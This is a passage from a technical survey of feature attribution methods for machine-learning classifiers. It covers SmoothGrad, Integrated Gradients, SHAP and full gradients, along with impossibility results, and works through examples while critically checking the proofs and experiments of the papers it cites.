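The result also depends on how the samples are drawn. If u and v vary independently, a surrogate that uses only income explains none of the variance, so anyone who checked its accuracy would see that it fails. Potyka and colleagues note that the problem gets worse when the samples follow the distribution of the real data. Independent sampling avoids the problem but includes applicants who are unlikely to exist.

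Even a surrogate with the right features can miss what makes a model useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions across the whole dataset. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Its R² on the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear regression trained directly on the costs. The surrogate was meant to describe the network, so its lower accuracy on the actual costs does not make it unfaithful. But the small part of the network's behaviour that it missed included what made the network more accurate than linear regression.

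### Simple maps and faithful maps

SmoothGrad's pictures are easier to read than plain gradients because averaging removes fine detail, some of which may describe the model. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both the gain in simplicity and the loss of information about the model. They break an image explanation into spatial frequencies, where high frequencies correspond to fine detail, and define its complexity as the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each.

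One measure of faithfulness is the "explanation gap", the squared difference between the gradients of the model and of the smoother function that a method implicitly explains. For many methods nobody can write that function down, so the absolute difference in complexity between the explanation and the plain gradient serves as a proxy. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

Each cell gives the complexity and then the gap, in the paper's units, averaged over 1,000 images. The first two columns show convolutional networks that were trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and differ in their activation function. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet. GradCAM produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network.

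| Method | ReLU network | Smooth network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390, 0 | 0.202, 0 | 0.263, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286, 0.104 | 0.196, 0.005 | 0.247, 0.017 |
| GradCAM | 0.293, 0.097 | 0.177, 0.025 | 0.133, 0.130 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396, 0.007 | 0.205, 0.003 | 0.253, 0.010 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad reduced complexity by about a quarter and had the largest gap. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad changed complexity little, while GradCAM halved it and had by far the largest gap.

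The proxy can show that an explanation differs from the gradient, but a small gap does not show that the two agree. The measure is unaffected by shifts and rotations, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, so a gradient map moved to the wrong part of the image would have a gap of zero. A map with every sign reversed would also have a gap of zero. The small gaps for Integrated Gradients show only that its maps are about as grainy as the gradient's.

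A smooth network can give simple explanations without a gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced each ReLU with log(1 + e^(kz))/k, the smooth imitation described in the previous section, with k = 0.9. The network's plain gradient had a complexity of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. On four image datasets, with ten training runs for each, complexity rose on average as k increased and the activation came closer to ReLU. ReLU networks usually learned faster, so the researchers stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy for each dataset to make the comparison fair. This approach requires being able to choose how the model is trained. Retraining a network already in use would produce a different network, and the simpler gradient would explain the new one.

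## Scores measured against a reference input

The gradient and its smoothed versions measure how the output would change if a feature changed. Contribution scores instead assign each feature a share of C(x) − C(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input x and at a reference input x′. In a linear model, as in the first example of the two patients, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its values in x and x′. A nonlinear classifier has no such obvious division, and the two best-known methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, assign the shares differently.

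### Integrated Gradients

Suppose we move from x′ to x in a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the input is x′ + t(x − x′), and feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Write ∂ᵢC for the partial derivative with respect to feature i. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂ᵢC(x′ + t(x − x′)).

Each term in this sum belongs to one feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, credits each feature with its own term, added up over the whole path:

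IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢC(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the average slope in feature i along the line, so the score is the change in the feature times its average slope. The scores of all the features add up to the integral of the total rate of change, which equals C(x) − C(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, a property called completeness.

The heart-disease model gives a risk of 0.401 for the patient with a pressure of 140 and a glucose of 6, and 0.119 for the reference patient with a pressure of 120 and a glucose of 5. Integrated Gradients attributes 0.176 of the difference to pressure and 0.106 to glucose, the same ratio as for the logit. Measuring glucose in mg/dL makes its difference from the reference 18 times larger and its slope 18 times smaller, so its score stays at 0.106, whereas the same change of units reversed the ranking of the gradient scores.

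To compute the integral, one adds up gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the calculation needs more points.

Contribution scores and gradient scores can have opposite signs. For φ(x²) at −0.5 with a reference of 0, the only feature's contribution score is the whole change in output, 0.562 − 0.5 = +0.06, while the gradient is −0.25. Both are correct, because moving from 0 to −0.5 raised the output by 0.06, and a small increase from −0.5 would lower it. The average slope along the path is also negative, at −0.12, and the score is positive only because the feature moved in the negative direction. With a reference of −2, the score would be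 −0.42.

Potyka and colleagues object that averaging can suggest a steady effect where none exists. For example, with an input of 1 and a reference of −1, the score is zero because the outputs at the two points are equal, even though the output falls and then rises between them.

### Completeness in networks with kinks

The proof above works for any classifier with a continuous gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claimed completeness for the wider class of functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Ordinary networks do not behave like this, because their outputs change by at most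 a fixed multiple of the change in input. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with this bound if they are differentiable at almost every point of the path.

A path that runs along a kink violates this condition. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink of max(x₁, x₂). Standard software takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be 0. If a network computes the function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x₁ therefore gets a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. If it computes the same function as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the scores swap. Both sets of scores sum to 1, the change in the function's output, so the completeness check would not reveal the problem.

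Replacing the ReLU with its smooth approximation log(1 + e^(kz))/k gives each feature a score of 0.5 for any k. When the path meets kinks only at isolated points, the choice makes little difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, under a slightly more general condition, the smooth network's scores approach those of the ReLU network as k grows.

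### Is the straight line the only choice?

Integrated Gradients has three other properties that its inventors wanted. A feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero (the dummy axiom). If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores (implementation invariance), at least where the gradient exists. But any other path from x′ to x would do as well. If γ(t) is the position on the path at time t, the score

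∫₀¹ ∂ᵢC(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

has all these properties, and the proof of completeness is the same.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* made two claims about uniqueness, one of which was that path methods are the only methods with these four properties. It based this claim on Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing a project's cost among its users, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem does not apply to classifiers, whose outputs can fall as well as rise. Friedman considered only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and averages over such paths. Without his restrictions on costs and shares, methods that use paths with reversals also have the four properties.

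Methods that integrate gradients along a path from the reference to the input can produce strange scores if the path doubles back. For the function x₁x₂, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path could go once anticlockwise around the unit square and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as they should, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output anywhere on the square.

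Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never decreases as features move from their reference values towards their input values. With this axiom added, the remaining methods are exactly the averages over paths along which no feature reverses direction. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the original four properties alone force a method to be an average over paths of some kind.

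The second claim was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. This means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the reference. Lerma and Lucas found that the requirement says nothing about features whose values differ, so the path can bend there. (Their own example of such a path is not always monotonic, as they say it is. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), its first coordinate initially falls below 0.)

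In a simpler example, feature i completes a fraction t^(1+|xᵢ−x′ᵢ|) of its change by time t. Features with equal values move together, which preserves symmetry, but features that change by different amounts move at different speeds. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 2), this method gives scores of 0.8 and 1.2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1 for both. Changing the unit of x₂ so that all its values halve makes the path straight and changes both scores to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the claim holds if scores are also required not to depend on units or zero points. Among single paths that never turn back, only the straight line meets this requirement and preserves symmetry.

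They also prove characterisations that do not involve paths. One combines completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom with a condition on slopes. If one feature's slope is everywhere at least as large as another's, its score per unit of change must be at least as large too. This condition would suit the lender in Chen's example of late payments.

The corrections have been slow to spread. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cites the original theorem as showing that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also treats symmetry as singling out the straight line. Researchers continue to propose other paths. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses one that follows a graph of which features cause which. Its method is always complete, but it preserves symmetry and linearity only under conditions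 on the graph and on the model fitted to it.

### Choosing the reference

For deep networks, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference that carries no signal and whose output is close to zero, such as a black image. Many inputs can share the same output, and using different ones as the reference can give different scores. In the heart-disease model, a patient with a pressure of 96 and a glucose of 7 has the same risk, 0.119, as the reference patient at 120 and 5. Using that patient as the reference instead changes the contribution of our patient's pressure to the logit from 1.0 to 2.2 and that of glucose from +0.6 to −0.6, while the total stays at 1.6.

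The second condition is hard to apply to a medical record, because no blood pressure reading represents the absence of blood pressure. It also causes problems for images, because a feature at its reference value always gets a score of zero. With a black reference, the black pixels of a blackbird score zero even if the network uses them to recognise the bird. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a small example of the same effect. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a reference of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of 0.5, while a reference of (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

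Averaging the scores over many references, such as the patients in a dataset, avoids relying on a single one. As Lundstrom and colleagues note, the scores then add up to C(x) minus the average output of the references. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead draws its references from the line between x′ and x. Its scores add up to C(x) minus the average output along that line, so they are not complete with respect to x′. For φ(x²) at −0.5, with an initial reference of 0 and evenly spread draws, this reduces the score from 0.062 to 0.041.

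The reference input is easy to choose when the question already contains a comparison. If a rejected applicant asks how they differ from people who were only just accepted, those people are the reference. Without such a question, the reference cannot be derived from the model.

### SHAP on continuous features

SHAP compares an input with a whole population, and it switches features one at a time instead of moving them together. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep the patient's values and the rest take the values of a random person X from the data:

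v(S) = E[C(x_S, X_rest)].

When S is empty, this is the average output over the population. When S contains all k features, it is C(x). Now add the features to S in a random order. The SHAP score of feature i is the average increase in v when feature i joins:

SHAPᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. In any order, the increases add up to C(x) − E[C(X)], so SHAP is complete, with the population's average output in place of C(x′).

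If the population consists only of our reference patient, SHAP becomes the baseline Shapley value. Switching pressure from 120 to 140 raises the risk by 0.150 if glucose is still at 5 and by 0.203 if it is already at 6. The average is 0.177, almost the same as the 0.176 from Integrated Gradients.

The two methods can differ much more. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers min(x₁, x₂) with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley value gives each feature 0.5. The paper calls a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the Shapley value naive for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with a reference of (0, 0), where it splits the output equally, while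 Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101.

The combinations in a SHAP score are sets of features, and k features have 2ᵏ of them, however many values each feature can take. Potyka and colleagues were therefore mistaken when they wrote that exact SHAP scores are impossible to compute if even one feature has infinitely many values, because "there is an infinite number of combinations". Continuity affects only the average over X, which becomes an integral. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* defines SHAP for real-valued inputs this way, as a finite sum with an expectation inside.

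In practice, software replaces the expectation with an average over some rows of data. With 8 features and 100 rows, computing that average exactly takes at most 256 × 100 = 25,600 model runs, which is manageable for a small classifier. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets of features, so exact computation is often impractical, as Potyka and colleagues said.

A linear model needs no sampling of sets at all. If the output is b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, adding feature i to S replaces a random value Xᵢ with the patient's value xᵢ. This raises v by the same amount whatever S contains, and therefore

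SHAPᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

### Two kinds of average

The definition above is the interventional version of SHAP, which draws the missing features from the population without regard to the fixed ones. The conditional version averages only over people who share the fixed values, so v(S) = E[C(X) | X_S = x_S]. The two versions agree when the features are independent. The linear formula holds for the interventional version without this assumption, but the conditional version needs it or a similar one.

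Interventional and conditional SHAP can give very different scores when features are correlated. In the invented credit model described earlier, the score equals v, a standardised feature of the applicant's area. The model ignores the applicant's standardised income u, which has a correlation of 0.95 with v. For an applicant with u = v = 1, interventional SHAP gives income 0 and area 1. Conditional SHAP gives income 0.475 and area 0.525, because knowing only that u = 1 raises the expected score to 0.95 (if the features are jointly normal).

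Conditional SHAP therefore credits a feature that has no effect on the model's output. That is defensible if someone wants to know what can be inferred about the prediction from a feature, but it makes the score partly a description of the data. The interventional version seems the better choice for faithfulness to C, but it runs the model on combinations of values that may rarely occur.

Researchers have not settled on either the interventional or the conditional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for managing risk. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator, uses the interventional version by default.

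### The experiments of 2022

In the comparison with logistic weights described earlier, Potyka and colleagues used data on 768 people tested for diabetes, 1,372 genuine and forged banknotes, and 569 breast tumours. Besides the gradient and SHAP, they tested LIME and SILO, a method that uses a random forest to find training cases similar to the input and fits a linear model to them. On each dataset, they also trained a neural network with five hidden layers of eight neurons.

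The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the logistic regressions' weights or the networks' gradients, averaged over the test inputs.

| Model and dataset | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Logistic, banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Logistic, tumours | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |
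| Network, diabetes | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.256 |
| Network, banknotes | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.640 | 0.260 |
| Network, tumours | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

They said SHAP's scores looked "quite random" and suspected that Shapley value theory, which comes from a discrete setting, depends too heavily on sampling when features are continuous.

The linear formula gives a different explanation. Suppose the average patient in a dataset has a pressure of 130 and a glucose of 5.5. For our patient, at 140 and 6, the SHAP scores for the logit are 0.5 for pressure and 0.3 for glucose. For a patient at 120 and 5, they are −0.5 and −0.3. Glucose has the larger weight, 0.6 against 0.05 for pressure. Ranked by signed score, pressure comes first for the first patient and glucose for the second, so the rank correlations with the weights are −1 and +1. Their average is zero, although every score is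 exact.

The average correlation between SHAP scores and weights is also exactly zero in any linear model whose inputs are spread symmetrically around their mean, whatever the weights are and however strongly the features depend on one another. Each input has a mirror image on the other side of the mean, whose SHAP scores have the same size but opposite signs. This reverses their ranking, so the two correlations with the weights cancel. Real data are not perfectly symmetric, and Potyka and colleagues explained the probability instead of the logit, so accurate SHAP scores should produce small positive or negative average correlations.

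Sampling noise explains the results less well. SHAP's correlation with the logistic weights was closest to zero on the banknote data, which have only four features and therefore 16 feature subsets to evaluate. The correlation was highest on the tumour data, which have 30 features, so an estimate can use only a tiny fraction of the subsets.

SHAP scores therefore measure something other than the weights. Anyone who knew the patient's values and the population averages could recover each weight exactly by dividing the logit's SHAP score for that feature by xᵢ − E[Xᵢ], unless this difference is zero. The criticism still holds for anyone who reads SHAP scores as sensitivities, because the scores' signs are not faithful. But if Potyka and colleagues had taken contributions as the truth, the gradient, not SHAP, would have had a correlation near zero.

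SILO's low score on the tumour data is a more serious failure, because SILO is meant to estimate slopes. For the first tumour in the test set, it gave mean area a score of −0.953, though that feature's weight is 1.446. This is probably because the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus almost determine one another, so a linear model fitted to real tumours can hardly separate their effects.

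LIME's success probably depended on switching off its default bins. With the bins on, LIME would have given a feature whose value fell in the lowest quartile a score of the wrong sign, as it did for the patient at 110 mmHg in the previous section. The average correlation of 1.000 on the banknotes suggests that Potyka and colleagues had switched them off.

### A probable error in the SHAP scores

For the first test case in each dataset, Potyka and colleagues list the logistic weights and every method's scores, which allows a check by completeness. Dividing a gradient score by its weight gives C(1 − C), so in the diabetes case C is either 0.255 or 0.745. The SHAP scores add up to C minus the average output. Their sum is 0.096, so the average output must be either 0.159 or 0.649.

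Neither value fits, because the average prediction of an ordinary logistic regression on its training data equals the share of positive cases, and only 34.9 per cent of the people in this dataset have diabetes. But 0.649 is very close to the 65.1 per cent who do not. The implied average is also close to the share of negative cases in the other two datasets. It is 0.551 for the banknotes, of which 55.5 per cent are in the negative class, and 0.626 for the tumours, of which 62.7 per cent are benign.

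It seems that the SHAP scores explain the probability of the negative class, whereas the weights and the gradient describe the positive class. Correcting this would reverse the sign of every SHAP score and change the three correlations with the weights to −0.166, 0.073 and −0.272. The correlations would be as weak as before, as expected from the symmetry argument, so the correction would not make SHAP a better sensitivity score. But the apparent mismatch means that the signs of the published SHAP scores are unreliable.

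The paper gives no individual scores for the neural networks, so the same check is impossible there. Those results are also harder to interpret for another reason. The gradient's correlation of 1.000 is its agreement with itself, and the other figures measure only similarity to the gradient. Potyka and colleagues say this themselves, noting that a low correlation is difficult to interpret, though their conclusion still calls gradient scores preferable. (Their networks used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, apart from size and training time. The default activation is ReLU, so these were not strictly differentiable classifiers.)

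The gradient's speed advantage over SHAP doesn't depend on what counts as the truth. The gradient took at most 0.32 milliseconds per explanation in these experiments, while SHAP took between 178 milliseconds and 3.2 seconds.

### Reporting the choices

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and sorts them into five kinds: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule some methods use to pass credit back through a network's layers. According to the paper, a method is not flawed because its scores change with the reference, but researchers are at fault if they do not state the reference or if they present the resulting scores as the only correct ones.

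The survey turns this into a checklist of ten items for published work. Three are the exact output being explained, including its class; the definition of a feature; and the reference or population. Four describe the method: how it treats absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and the number of samples, with an estimate of their error. The last three are evidence that the scores depend on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

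The 2022 paper names its SHAP software and mentions trying "different settings", but it does not state the population that supplied the missing values, the version of the average or the number of samples. Readers could look these up in the public code, but the results are hard to interpret without them.

When two methods disagree, the survey also proposes first checking that both explain the same output, then comparing their references and their treatment of absent features, and then measuring the sampling error. The disagreement is real only if all of these match. The survey adds that agreement between plain gradients and KernelSHAP would be "strange", since they compute different quantities. The 2022 comparison would probably have failed the first check, because the two methods seem to have explained opposite classes.

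## Properties that no attribution method can combine

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) argued in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, for piecewise linear models, no single score per feature can in general measure both sensitivity and contribution. Such a score would have to depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, as the gradient does, and also account for the model's output, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do.

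### Local scores that account for the output

A piecewise linear model, such as the logit of a ReLU network, equals w·x + b within each piece, and each piece has its own w and b. Srinivas and Fleuret call a score weakly dependent on the input if it depends only on the w and b of the piece containing the input. The gradient, w, is one such score.

If completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the reference output, it conflicts with weak dependence. Weakly dependent scores stay fixed within a piece, but complete scores must vary with the output, which changes within the piece unless w is zero.

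Srinivas and Fleuret aim for a stronger result, because they accept any formula that recovers the output from the scores and the input. The gradient nearly allows this, since multiplying each derivative by its feature's value and adding the products gives w·x, which differs from the output only by b. They argue that, because a linear piece with k features has k + 1 parameters but an explanation has only k scores, two different linear functions must share the same scores, and no formula can then recover both. Counting alone does not establish this, because a single score could encode both b and w₁ by interleaving their decimal digits. The argument holds if the scores vary continuously with w and b, which rules out such encodings.

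However, the gradient is enough in a ReLU network without biases (the constants added inside each layer), because b is then zero in every piece. It is also enough when the input and the reference lie in the same piece, because the difference in output is then w·(x − x′).

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function of two features that is discontinuous away from the line x₁ = x₂. A continuous function gives the same scores:

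f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1)

When both features exceed 1, this equals 3x₁ + x₂. With a reference of (0, 0), the scores are as follows.

| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

At (1.5, 1.5), Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ first, although the output there is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive, but the contributions are correct because the output rises faster with x₂ when the inputs are below 1. This early rise makes up a smaller share of the total as the inputs grow.

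Their way out is to report more numbers. Multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number k multiplies its output by k, and differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives f(x) = x·∇f(x). A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. For a network with biases bⱼ, therefore,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

At (4, 0.5) in the example, the gradient is (3, 3), so the features account for 12 + 1.5 = 13.5. The bias of −1 inside the first ReLU accounts for −2, and the total is the output, 11.5. Srinivas and Fleuret call the gradient and the bias terms together the full gradient. It is constant within each piece, and together with the input, it determines the output exactly. For 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where the gradient is zero, the full gradient attributes the whole output to the constant 1 outside the ReLU.

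The individual bias terms depend on how the network is built, not just on the function it computes. For example, ReLU(x + 5) − 5 equals x for inputs above −5 and has bias terms 5 and −5, but another network could compute the same function with no biases. Only the sum of the bias terms depends on the function alone, and it equals f(x) − x·∇f(x). Anyone with the input, output and gradient can calculate this sum, so they lose no information because of the theorem.

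For images, Srinivas and Fleuret use the individual terms to draw a heat map, FullGrad, which adds up the absolute values of the bias terms at each location. They acknowledge that the map, with one number per pixel, again cannot have both properties. When they blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels of ImageNet photographs, the output changed less with FullGrad than with four other methods. But FullGrad did poorly at identifying which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, because taking absolute values had removed the signs.

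### What complete scores reveal about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a complete score may carry no information about the model's behaviour near the input if the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP. A method is linear here if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. This property follows from the linearity and dummy axioms of the previous section. Completeness then fixes the score of feature j in such a model as fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the reference distribution.

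Suppose a reader uses only the attribution scores to choose between two possible responses of the output, such as rising and falling, when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. The reader may also randomize the choice. For each response, consider the model with that response for which the reader is least likely to choose correctly. Theorem 3.3 states that the reader's probabilities of being right for these two models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

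The theorem assumes that some of the reference distribution lies outside the interval of width 2δ, and that the class contains every model that behaves as specified inside the interval and is piecewise linear outside it.

The linear model of heart-disease risk shows how the proof works. Raising the pressure from the reference patient's 120 mmHg to our patient's 140 adds 1.0 to the logit. We can change the model so that the logit rises by 0.15 per mmHg from 120 to 130 and falls by 0.05 per mmHg after that. Pressure still contributes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and glucose still contributes 0.6, but a slightly higher pressure would now lower our patient's risk.

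The general proof constructs a model that keeps the specified behaviour inside the interval and follows a straight line outside it, with the slope chosen to give the feature any desired score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical scores. A reader who sees those scores and says "rising" with probability p is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one. The kinks where the line joins can be rounded off outside the interval, so the construction also works for differentiable classifiers.

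The construction can change the score less when the model's output is a probability. If a model has one feature and only 1 per cent of SHAP's reference population lies outside the interval, the model's behaviour outside it can change the score by at most 0.01, so the score does carry information about behaviour inside the interval.

Theorem 3.3 also concerns the worst models in the class, and ordinary models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for the functions axⁿ − x, explained at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of Xⁿ over the reference distribution is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the derivative differ in sign for at least a quarter of these functions.

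The proof also assumes that the reference values average zero, a condition the proposition omits. With n = 2 and a single reference of 0.8, the stated conditions hold, but the signs differ for only about 2 per cent of the functions. When the reference is this close to the input, a contribution score is roughly the slope times the distance between them, so it usually has the same sign as the slope.

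### The experiment with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues compared trained networks with the worst case on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset, with different random seeds. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels.

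In the recourse task, a method's scores had to predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave a higher average output. In the spurious-feature task, they had to predict whether changing the feature made the output vary more than in 80 per cent of a comparison set.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every dataset and task. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough for the gradient to describe their behaviour over larger distances.

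However, the recourse task put contribution scores at a disadvantage. The researchers predicted that raising a feature would help whenever its score exceeded a threshold, whether the feature was above or below its reference. In a linear model with symmetric data and the mean as the reference, each feature's score changes sign at its mean, as in the 2022 comparison, so this rule is no better than guessing.

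The experiments used two references for Integrated Gradients, the mean of each feature and its minimum. An input is never below the minimum, so the sign problem doesn't arise with that reference. The minimum generally gave better results, though they were often still close to guessing. The sign problem doesn't affect the theorem, which allows the reader to adapt the rule to the input. It also matters less for the spurious-feature task, which uses only the size of the score.

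### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend replacing the scores with repeated runs of the model, designed for the question at hand. Suppose the question is whether raising a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. One can draw n random values from that range, run the model on each, and report an effect if any output differs from the original. This test never reports an effect for a feature that has none.

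Detecting a real effect requires a limit L on the model's slope. If the output changes by ε at some point, it must differ from its original value over a stretch of length at least ε/L, because it cannot return any faster. The chance of missing the effect is therefore at most

(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The published theorem uses 2ε instead of ε, which is too optimistic when the peak is at the end of the range because it counts the stretch on both sides of the peak. Eleven random runs detect the effect at least 90 per cent of the time when L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. With the same parameters, three runs are certain to detect it if the feature is deliberately raised by 0.018, 0.033 and 0.047.

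The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same values of L, δ and ε, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a 90 per cent chance of detection. That figure matches their formula with 2ε, so it seems to assume a peak well inside the ten-dimensional box. If the output responds only near the far corner, the region to find is 2¹⁰ times smaller, and the same chance of detection requires about 22 million runs.

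### Does the gradient do better?

Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the gradient succeeds at a local task where complete and linear methods fail. The task is to distinguish insensitive models, whose output changes by at most δε/2 when the feature moves by up to δ, from sensitive ones, whose output changes by more than δε. According to Proposition 3.5, for every ε there is some δ at which the gradient separates the two groups perfectly. The proposition applies to any class of models that have a gradient at the input.

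The proposition is false as stated. The functions 0 and A(x − x₀)² both have a gradient of zero at x₀. Over any distance δ from x₀, the second function changes by Aδ², which exceeds δε when A > ε/δ. A gradient of zero therefore doesn't distinguish a model that ignores the feature from one that responds strongly to it.

The proof in the appendix is wrong because it chooses δ after the model. It takes δ from the definition of the derivative, which guarantees a suitable δ for each model separately, but the proposition needs one δ for the whole class. For A(x − x₀)², δ must shrink in proportion to 1/A, so no positive δ is small enough for every A.

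A curvature bound β that holds for every model in the class repairs the proposition. Let g be the derivative with respect to the feature. For any move of up to δ, the actual change differs from the gradient's prediction by at most βδ²/2. Dividing by δ gives

|g| ≤ ε/2 + βδ/2 for an insensitive model, and

|g| > ε − βδ/2 for a sensitive one.

If δ ≤ ε/(2β), these ranges do not overlap, and the reader can call a model sensitive exactly when |g| > 3ε/4. For any larger δ, the class of all functions with curvature bound β contains a sensitive model and an insensitive one with the same gradient, so the condition on δ cannot be relaxed.

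In the heart-disease model, β for pressure alone is 0.00024, so with ε = 0.01 per mmHg the gradient is enough to answer the question for any δ up to 20.8 mmHg. For δ = 20, the question is whether the risk changes by more than 0.2 or by at most 0.1. Our patient's derivative of 0.0120 is above the cut-off of 0.0075, which indicates a change of more than 0.2. Raising the pressure by 20 mmHg does add 0.244 to the risk. The missing assumption is the one that Günther and colleagues needed to make gradients informative.

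The companion result, Proposition 3.6, states that complete and linear methods cannot perform this task for classes that contain every piecewise linear function with a gradient at the input. The gradient also fails in those classes, because a function can be flat for a tiny distance and then climb steeply.

With a shared curvature bound, the methods differ again if the reference is far enough from the input. A model can rise with a slope just above ε for a distance of ε/(2β) and then bend back to its starting value, all within a distance of 3ε/β. If the reference is at least 3ε/β from the input, a sensitive model can have the same output at both. Its contribution score is then zero, like that of a model that ignores the feature, but its gradient is nonzero.

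### Advice that changes smoothly

Someone refused a loan may care most about what to change. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) asked whether attribution scores can always point towards a helpful change while also varying continuously, so that similar people receive similar advice.

Fokkema and colleagues consider a person at x who can move at most a distance δ and needs to reach some level of utility, for example an increase of τ in the model's output. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its scores, read as a vector, point from x towards a good enough input whenever one is reachable. The length of the vector doesn't matter. If no reachable input is good enough, the scores can be anything.

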